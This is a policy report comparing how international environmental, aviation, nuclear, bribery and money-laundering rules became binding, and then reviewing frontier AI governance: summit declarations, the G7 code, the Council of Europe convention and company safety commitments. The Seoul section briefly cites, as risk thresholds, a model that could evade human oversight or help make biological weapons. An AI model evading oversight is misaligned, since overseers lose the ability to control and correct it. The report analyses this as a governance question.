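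DuPont resumed its research on CFC substitutes only in 1986, with treaty talks under way, so the popular account that the Montreal Protocol was easy because substitutes already existed is mostly wrong. Producers had stopped looking for substitutes around 1981 because, according to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021), they expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. In October 1986, DuPont said that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives.

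In a revised version of the paper, Dugoua (2023) tested whether the treaty made a difference by comparing the number of American patents that mention 14 candidate substitutes with the number on chemicals that have similar industrial uses but no link to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or by 135% under a second method. The rise was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed them all at once. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two estimates are far apart, but substitutes seem to have been a reasonable prospect in 1987 and to have become products partly because of the treaty.

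States that stayed outside the protocol faced trade restrictions. The current rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, require parties to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, along with imports from them of listed products that contain those chemicals. The parties may exempt a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the limits. The restrictions apply to each chemical separately, so a state that has not accepted the controls on one substance counts as a non-party for that substance.

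This kind of trade penalty grows as more states join. Suppose staying out saves a country $10 million a year, but losing all trade in these goods would cost it $40 million a year. When members account for 10% of that trade, the country loses $4 million and stays out. Once they account for more than 25%, joining is cheaper. Without the trade rule, each new member gives nonmembers more reason to stay out, because they benefit from a better-protected ozone layer at no cost.

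The Montreal Protocol started from a strong position because the first 46 countries to ratify it included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Barrett writes that the parties never had to carry out their threat to restrict trade. Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016) uses ratification dates to estimate how strongly governments' decisions to join influenced one another. Dugoua cites his work as arguing that the trade measures promoted full participation, which the protocol reached in 2009.

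The threat was not enough to bring in the largest developing countries, China and India, which joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs of switching. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the resulting fund by July 2007. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits.

Under Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits for every party. The parties must first try to reach consensus, and the two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limits take effect after six months. Adding a chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

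This procedure formally removes the least willing state's veto, but the OECD study found that the parties had made these changes by consensus up to 1997. The possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments readier to compromise, but no vote is on record to test that. The 1987 version gave large consumers more protection by requiring the majority to represent at least half of world consumption. DeSombre notes that governments replaced this condition with the double majority in 1990.

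The limits tightened within five years under this system. By 1992 the parties had replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the adjustments they made that year in Copenhagen were binding on all parties.

Verification was good but imperfect. Parties report their production, and trade in these chemicals requires import and export licences, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Smuggling was still profitable in the 1990s, when high American taxes made legal CFCs expensive. DeSombre cites an industry estimate that up to 20% of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC. The next year they traced much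 of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### Aviation: comply or notify

Some rules bind states easily because a state that departs from them mainly hurts itself. Examples include the ITU's Radio Regulations and many aviation rules, since an airline that followed its own rules on altitude would endanger its passengers.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes standards on matters from pilots' licences to runway markings. A standard takes effect in four steps:

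1. ICAO's Council, a group of elected member states, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote.
2. The standard takes effect, usually after some months, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.
3. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply, or decides that it needs different rules, must notify ICAO immediately. If the Council has amended an existing standard, the state has sixty days.
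4. ICAO informs every other state of the difference.

The binding duty is therefore to comply or to notify. Over the high seas, however, Article 12 applies ICAO's rules to everyone. Governments let the ICAO Council vote on detailed standards partly because a state that loses the vote can opt out by filing a difference. Opting out openly also does less harm in aviation than it would in other fields, because foreign pilots can find out how the local rules differ. Notification is the weak point, as ICAO's audits have often found states that departed from a standard without reporting it.

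Coordination does not fully explain why states follow aviation rules. A government can save money by employing too few safety inspectors, and other countries' passengers bear some of the risk. The threat of losing access to foreign airports discourages this, because Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Since 1992 the American aviation regulator has assessed whether foreign governments meet those standards. It downgraded India in January 2014, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored India's rating in April 2015. Mexican airlines faced the same restriction from May 2021 to September 2023.

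### Nuclear accidents: fast treaties with modest duties

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites for signs of weapons work.

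Governments could act this fast partly because they had something to copy. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The duties were also small, as a comparison with the agency's other texts on nuclear safety shows:

| Text | Legal status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification (1986) | Binding | Notify other states of an accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect their safety |
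| Convention on Assistance (1986) | Binding | When another state asks for help, say promptly whether any is available |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Binding | Have safety laws and a separate regulator; submit reports for review by other parties |
| IAEA safety standards | Voluntary, except in the agency's own operations and those it assists | Detailed technical guidance on design, siting and operation |
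| Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety (2015) | Voluntary | Design new plants to prevent accidents that cause long-term contamination |

Under the early notification convention, governments do not have to report an accident whose effects stay within their borders, and they may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Neither 1986 convention covers how to run a reactor safely.

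The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that governments took eight years to adopt, contains few technical requirements. Parties meet every three years to review one another's reports, but a poor review carries no penalty. If a government cannot make an old reactor safe, the convention provides that plans to shut it down "should be implemented", which is the wording of a recommendation. The precise rules remain in the IAEA's standards, which are voluntary, though many national regulators use them.

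Another disaster, the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, did not produce a stricter safety convention. Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring new plants to be able to prevent long-term contamination and older ones to move towards the same goal. In 2014 the parties voted to send it to a diplomatic conference, but the United States and Russia were among its opponents. In February 2015 the conference gave up on the amendment and retreated to the Vienna Declaration, which has similar aims but no legal force. European Union governments had already made a similar objective binding among themselves in 2014.

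Chernobyl and Fukushima suggest that a disaster can speed up agreement on duties that governments find easy to meet, but may not persuade them to accept burdensome ones.

### Bribery and money laundering: hardening with and without a treaty

After the United States outlawed bribery of foreign officials in 1977, it sought a way to bind its competitors to similar rules. The UN did not provide one, but the OECD eventually did. In May 1994 the OECD Council recommended that members take effective steps against bribery in international business. Several members, including France and Germany, still let companies claim tax deductions for foreign bribes. A working group began to examine members' laws, and in 1996 the Council also recommended ending the deductions. In 1997 members decided to negotiate a convention, which they signed that December.

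France and Germany preferred a treaty because it would require competitors to act too. American officials wanted governments to pass national laws quickly and feared that treaty talks would cause delay. The two sides agreed on a treaty with a short deadline. It would take effect once five of the ten largest exporters, with at least 60% of the ten's combined exports, had ratified it, which happened in February 1999.

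The bribery convention has no trade penalties, and its parties rely mainly on reviewing one another. Enforcement has been uneven. In 2006 Britain stopped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The OECD group criticised Britain repeatedly, and Parliament passed a stricter law in 2010. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the American law, and prosecutors resumed that June under narrower guidelines. The treaty requires governments to make bribery a crime but leaves them considerable freedom over which cases to pursue.

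The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, works without a treaty, and its forty recommendations are not legally binding. Under them, governments should, among other things, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

Much of that commitment comes from fear of being listed. Assessors from other countries examine a state's laws and how well they work. The FATF then publishes a "grey list" of states with serious weaknesses. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and calls for countermeasures against them. Banks treat business with listed countries as riskier, so they ask for more documents, charge more or close accounts. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated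 in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The effect is hard to isolate, because listed countries often have other economic problems.

Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, rewrote its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing to get off it. Listing has had less effect on North Korea and Iran, which sanctions had already cut off from most foreign banks. The effect of the penalty therefore depends on a state wanting access to the world's financial centres. Governments have also written many of the recommendations into national and European Union law, so a bank that ignores them may be breaking the law even though its government broke no treaty.

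### Conditions that the cases share

The table sets six possible conditions against the cases.

| Condition | Ozone | Aviation | Nuclear accidents (1986) | Nuclear safety (1994) | Bribery | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers or leading states | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, exporters | Yes, financial centres |
| Substitutes in prospect | Yes | Not relevant | Not relevant | No | Not relevant | Not relevant |
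| Verification | Trade data and air measurements | Audits | Radiation detectable abroad | Peer review | Peer review | Peer review |
| Penalty for outsiders or violators | Trade ban | Loss of flights | None | None | None | Listing |
| Shock | Ozone hole | None | Chernobyl | Chernobyl, years earlier | None comparable | Attacks of September 2001, for rules on terrorist financing |
| Self-enforcing coordination | No | Largely | No | No | No | No |
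| Result | Binding and increasingly strict | Binding duty to comply or notify | Binding but modest | Binding but modest | Binding, unevenly enforced | Voluntary but costly to ignore |

The ozone case meets five of the six conditions, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. The effect of having few producers is especially hard to separate from the effect of prospective substitutes, because the same companies made both the ozone-depleting chemicals and the substitutes. Every case with a penalty also has verification, because a government cannot punish a violation it cannot detect. In the 1986 conventions, the shock coincided with low costs and ready-made texts.

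Barrett's comparison of Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol has the same problem. He argues that a treaty must get states to join, get them to comply and require substantial changes, and that Kyoto did none of these. Kyoto lacked an effective penalty, but it also covered most of the energy economy, where substitutes cost more and there were far more emitters. Barrett acknowledges that ozone was the easier problem. Like Guzman, he warns that penalties may lead governments to weaken a treaty's terms.

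The table leaves out the motive of a home state that has already restricted its own companies. The United States had restricted its companies on CFCs and bribery before it pressed for international rules on them, and it had made money laundering a crime three years before the G7 created the FATF.

The rules that carry real consequences for outsiders or violators, on ozone, aviation and money laundering, have the clearest effects on conduct, and one of these three sets is voluntary. The other rules are either modest or unevenly enforced. But six cases are too few to generalize from, especially since all of them ended in rules of some kind.

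### What researchers make of the analogies for AI

Researchers often look to nuclear technology for models of AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most also stress its limits. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, and private companies play a much larger part in developing AI than they did in early nuclear research. Governments also agree less widely on the dangers of AI than they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

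In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. One of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to the study, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other states from acquiring the bomb.

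Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. It can supply concepts for analysing rivalry, show what is unlikely to work and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not evidence that a copied institution would succeed. Other researchers combine features of several bodies, including ICAO, the IPCC and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

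Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only states with certified regulation of frontier AI should be able to import the most advanced chips. He bases the proposal on the nuclear treaties, but the penalty resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rule. He reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. The proposal assumes that better AI will continue to need more computing power, and Belfield concedes that it would be much less compelling otherwise. Hatz adds that anyone who obtains a trained model can run it without repeating the training, a risk with no close nuclear equivalent.

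Hatz's review does not discuss the two accident conventions of 1986. They may be the easier precedent to copy, since governments accepted them within five months and they required no inspectors.

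## What governments have agreed on frontier AI since 2023

Between the first AI summit in November 2023 and the G7 meeting of June 2026, governments issued several voluntary texts on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. These were summit declarations, a code of conduct for companies and a UN resolution that created a forum for discussion. None is comparable to the two treaties on nuclear accidents that governments adopted within five months of Chernobyl. The one binding text on AI is a Council of Europe convention, which lets each state decide how to deal with its companies.

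No summit host had proposed a treaty, so the declarations were not a retreat from a binding agreement. They differ in which governments signed them and in how firm their safety commitments are.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government (2023) called the summit's declaration a "world-first agreement". South Korea, France and India hosted the later summits. The table also includes the G7's 2026 meeting at Évian in France, which belongs to a separate series.

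| Text | Who adopted it | Strongest wording on safety | Deadline or review | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Governments "resolve" to work together for safe AI | None, except a further summit | No participant |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | They "call for" closer cooperation | None | China |
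| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | They plan to propose thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit | China, which attended |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, with the EU and the African Union | They "affirm" safe AI as one of several priorities | None, except follow-up at other meetings | United States, United Kingdom |
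| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | They "recognise" the importance of security | None | No leading AI power |
| G7 texts, Évian, June 2026 | The G7 | Commitments on the safety of children | None on frontier models | No member |

At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They left prevention mostly to national policy and to developers, whom they encouraged to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. Both the United States and China had to accept the text, which fits the argument that the least willing state determines how strong an agreement can be. But the drafts are not public, so it is hard to tell which government kept this one from being stronger.

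A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the British chair's account of a session on testing AI models, attended by ten governments, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not in the group. A chair's statement is about the weakest kind of text, because nobody signs it. Some testing still followed. Tanner and colleagues report that the American government's testing centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to evaluate models before release. The statement probably did little to bring this about, since Britain and the United States had both announced testing institutes by the time it came out.

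The same ten governments and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later. The next day a larger group of ministers made the most specific promise of the series, to work on thresholds for severe risk. These are levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. Their examples included a model that could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon and one that could evade human oversight. The ministers meant to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

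The Paris statement contained no thresholds. France had broadened the agenda to include jobs, culture and the environmental impact of AI, and the signatories dealt with safety mainly by commending the two earlier summits. No government lost anything by missing the Seoul deadline. This illustrates the drawback of Guzman's case for voluntary texts, that governments have little reason to keep a promise if they lose little by breaking it. Companies also made a parallel set of promises at Seoul, with the same deadline.

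The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, as one would expect from the government of the country that hosts most of the leading companies. Britain also hosts an important AI industry, but its government said the text was too weak because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

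Neither government could stop the other sixty from signing. The statement was voluntary and imposed no legal duty, but the United States still declined to sign because it objected to the statement's content and direction.

A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration. It was largely about spreading the benefits of AI, and its passage on security referred to voluntary measures led by industry. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could hold that position and still sign because the text required nothing of it. The declaration had the support of 86 countries, the most of any in the series, and some of the series' weakest language on safety. But three years of declarations are too few to establish a trend, and each host chose its own theme.

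### Évian and the Hiroshima code of conduct

G7 leaders had a working lunch at Évian with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce. Tanner and colleagues describe nine declarations from the summit. The one on children contains commitments to design AI products for safety from the start, to suit them to the user's age and to act together against AI-generated images of child abuse. The talks on AI otherwise focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

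G7 governments host many of the leading developers, so one would expect the home-state explanation to apply at the Évian summit. It fits the absence of any commitment on frontier models. It fits the declaration on children less well, since governments used that declaration to ask something of the same companies. Governments may find it easier to press companies on a harm that voters already know about and that existing products are causing.

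The G7 had written its main text on advanced AI earlier, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, its leaders published the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It lists eleven actions. Developers should, among other things:

- identify and reduce risks before and after release;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
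- share information about incidents;
- protect their models against theft.

The G7's code of conduct has no legal force, and the governments behind it left the details to the developers, in line with the argument that developers know the technology best. The usual reply is that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have done anything. The G7 responded by having the OECD collect reports. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire that covers risk assessment, security, governance, incidents and research. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them.

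The reporting duty therefore applies only to organisations that have volunteered for it. Thirteen companies pledged to take part when the framework opened, and 20 organisations reported in the first round in spring 2025. These included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and some small firms, but no leading Chinese developer. Forty-nine countries and regions joined a "friends group" for the process when the group started in May 2024.

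It is hard to say whether 20 is a good result because nobody had specified which organisations should report. Having comparable answers in one place is useful to researchers and regulators. But a developer that already publishes its safety policies gives up little by filling in the form, and one that publishes nothing can ignore it. High participation would therefore not show that the code has depth, in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors.

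In May 2026 G7 digital ministers updated the reporting framework. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version draws on additional sources of data, and officials want organisations to adopt the OECD's common scheme for classifying AI incidents. A month later the leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process. The framework continues without their endorsement, but a voluntary scheme depends on political attention more than a treaty does because it does not oblige anyone to keep reporting.

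### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the clearest case of dilution in this field. The Council set out to write a binding treaty and did so, but the drafters weakened its requirements.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the weakening to the choice of instrument. A feasibility study of December 2020 proposed a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in applying them. The study reasoned that detailed duties might be premature, that states would be more willing to join a framework convention, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

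The published drafts show what went next. The first draft, of June 2022, covered AI systems regardless of whether a public body or a private company was behind them. It also gave people specific rights, including a right to human review and a right to know that they were dealing with a machine. In July 2023 the drafters removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights, and neither returned. The final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), leaves states with these obligations:

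- **Public authorities:** a state must apply the convention to them and to companies acting on their behalf.
- **Other companies:** a state must "address" the risks they create. It can apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and may change its mind at any time.
- **National security:** a state need not apply the convention, provided that its activities respect international law and democratic institutions.
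- **National defence:** the convention does not cover it.
- **Research and development:** the convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Two of these matter especially for frontier AI. Much of the concern about the most capable models is over what developers do before release, which the last exemption largely excludes. Stoyanova also points out that the official explanatory report accepts "voluntary measures" as a way to satisfy the duty on companies. A government could therefore join a binding treaty and meet its main obligation on frontier developers by pointing to the developers' own pledges. In the notation of Abbott and colleagues, the company clause is roughly [O,–,–], the same as the 1985 ozone convention.

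Stoyanova does not think that abstract wording necessarily makes the convention's obligations weak. The convention requires conformity with human rights law, and judges can use its principles to develop that law. This argument is fair for Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights can fill in vague rules much as the European courts did with early competition law. It is less persuasive for signatories outside the court's jurisdiction, such as the United States, Canada and Japan.

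*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. The United States would accept binding rules on government use of AI but not on companies, and Canada, Japan and Britain backed this position. In early 2024 these governments and Israel threatened not to sign a treaty that covered private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The European Commission wanted companies covered by default, with a right for states to exempt them. It settled for requiring each state to declare its choice on covering companies.

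The outcome looks like a government protecting its companies, and American industry did lobby for it. In January 2024 the software trade association SIIA (2024) urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose "binding standards for private industry" in the treaty. But Hoxtell also gives a domestic reason, which is that Congress had passed no general law on AI. The Biden administration could therefore promise only what a president can do under existing law, which meant controlling federal agencies and their contractors. This is the ratification explanation, and as at Paris in 2015, it predicts the same outcome as industry protection. The public evidence doesn't show whether American negotiators would have accepted more if Congress had allowed it.

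The roles were reversed on national security, where the EU was the least willing party. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting significant obligations. The EU's member states had insisted on keeping national security outside their own AI law, and they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it.

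European governments accepted weak obligations in the Council of Europe's AI convention so that more countries would join. They gave up little, because the EU's AI Act already set stricter rules for companies in the EU. The convention has not yet gained wide membership. By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). It takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, so it needs at least four more.

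Three of the 21 signatories have declared how they will treat companies. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, Norway will apply them directly and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but the present administration rejects international regulation of AI, so it is unlikely to ratify soon. The concession on companies may still succeed, since ratification can take years. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime took more than two and a half years to enter into force, and the United States took almost five to ratify it.

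When governments adopted the AI convention in May 2024, Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, saw the convention's exemptions as a warning that UN talks might not produce a binding treaty. UN members did not try to negotiate one.

### Why the UN dialogue ended in a summary

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with no text to adopt. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who chaired it with Egriselda López of El Salvador, hoped that it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", in remarks the ITU published beforehand. He was referring to the 1945 conference where delegates signed the UN's founding charter.

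In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" for up to two days a year, and told its two chairs to draft a summary. Governments don't vote on the summary or endorse it, so none can block it and none has promised anything in it.

On 17 July 2025, the negotiators' draft still provided for a declaration on AI governance that companies and campaign groups could endorse as well as governments. The final resolution replaced it with consultations, so governments no longer have to negotiate a declaration that critics could later cite against them.

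The chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's office for digital technologies:

- AI could do much for development, if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from it.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of a system.
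- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few if any governments would disagree with these, none of which concerns testing frontier models or limiting their use.

The emphasis on capacity reflects what governments asked for. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. The other groups included companies, researchers and campaigners, and most of them put safety first. A government can rank capacity first and still support safety rules, and those who sent submissions are not a representative sample. Even so, the result complicates the view that a few powerful states are holding back a majority that wants strict rules. Most UN members have no frontier developer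 to regulate and worry more about being left without the technology.

Governments' speeches in Geneva also differed on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights, while Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries, which spoke together with China, did not. The scholars conclude that universal access to AI is the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. They found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI as a threat to peace and security.

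Attendance was high, though counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while the legal scholars report 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. By either count, nearly twice as many countries took part as adopted the New Delhi declaration. Like New Delhi, the Dialogue supports the argument that a text all countries can accept will require little of them.

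Some participants proposed more practical work. Costa Rica suggested that willing countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours this approach as technical enough to survive political rivalry. The article concedes that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based.

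### Chinese and American groupings

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Agreements that found intergovernmental organisations are normally treaties, so this one may bind its members on matters such as voting, budgets and headquarters. Those obligations would not require them to do anything about AI itself, just as the OECD's founding convention did not oblige its members to adopt any particular rule.

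Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They spoke anonymously at a Western policy forum only days after the signing, so their judgement is early and possibly unsympathetic. China says it is offering to help countries build domestic AI industries, which is close to what governments ranked first in the UN consultations.

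China's organisation resembles the talks that Canada led on landmines and Norway led on cluster munitions only in starting with countries willing to join. It attracts members by offering access to technology, and there is no sign yet that they want stricter safety rules.

American policy since 2025 has also favoured smaller groups. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The main US effort is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure, which it launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including the EU and Germany, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the June meeting, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

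The Pax Silica texts are voluntary, but American control of chips and models gives them weight. According to the same discussion, the US government's delay of Anthropic's Fable 5 release made many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. The same kind of leverage made the money-laundering standards costly to ignore. Washington has used its leverage here to build a supply chain and has not made access depend on safety rules.

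Governments will discuss AI governance again in 2027, at the second UN Dialogue in New York in May and at an AI summit in Geneva.

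## Company safety commitments and the laws that followed

Governments have left most decisions about the safety of frontier models to the companies that develop them. The companies made detailed promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and six of them made another set in September 2026. California and the European Union have since turned several of these promises into legal duties, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. All of these duties come from domestic or EU law, because no treaty in force regulates what a frontier developer does.

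### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September and Apple joined a year later, making 16. They promised to:

- test models before release, partly with outside experts;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
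- protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that let anyone who has a copy run the model;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Where the commitments referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of mid-2023. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the administration announced the commitments together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

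The October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so the companies' safety commitments never became binding at the federal level.

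### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the summit where governments adopted the Seoul Declaration. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names among the signatories Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI of the United States, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China, whose government did not adopt the declaration. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, when the British government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, is not among the signatories listed there.

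Each company promised to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them;
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. set out what it would do if a model reached one, and in the extreme not develop or release the model at all.

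The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

The fourth promise is the most demanding that companies have made together, but it is only as strict as its thresholds. Tech Monitor reported during the Seoul summit that the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. They promised only to take input on them from outsiders such as governments.

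Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice significant help in making a known biological weapon, and another sets it at a model that can design a new weapon unaided. The first company would have to act on a model that only helps novices, while the second could release the same model, and both would have kept their commitments. The ministers at Seoul had planned to propose their own thresholds, which might have closed this gap, but the Paris statement contained none.

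### How far companies kept their promises

The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found twelve by March 2025. All twelve came from signatories, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline, including Mistral and Zhipu.ai. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind predated the commitments or appeared within days of them. The Seoul deadline probably influenced companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published theirs in the two weeks before the Paris summit.

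Lily Stelling and three colleagues assessed these frameworks for SaferAI, a French non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said at what capability they would pause development.

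A company can score low without breaking its commitment, because the Seoul text does not require a numerical limit. The study shows how little a company could write and still comply. It scores only documents, so a company with a good framework would score well even if its staff were careless.

The 2023 commitments had no such deliverable, which made them harder to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged just over 50%.

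The method cannot distinguish a company that neglects security from one that says nothing about it. Some silence is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But a company can safely state that it follows a named security standard or that an outside firm has tested its defences, so the eleven companies that scored zero still failed to account for the promise. Wang and her colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

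Several of the 2023 promises were too vague to score usefully. A company that publishes some research on bias has arguably prioritised research on risks to society, and nearly any medical or educational product helps with one of society's great challenges. Companies could keep the promise to share information without outsiders knowing, because most of the sharing would happen in private. Wang and her colleagues also complain that many of the commitments are underspecified and take little account of companies that build on somebody else's model.

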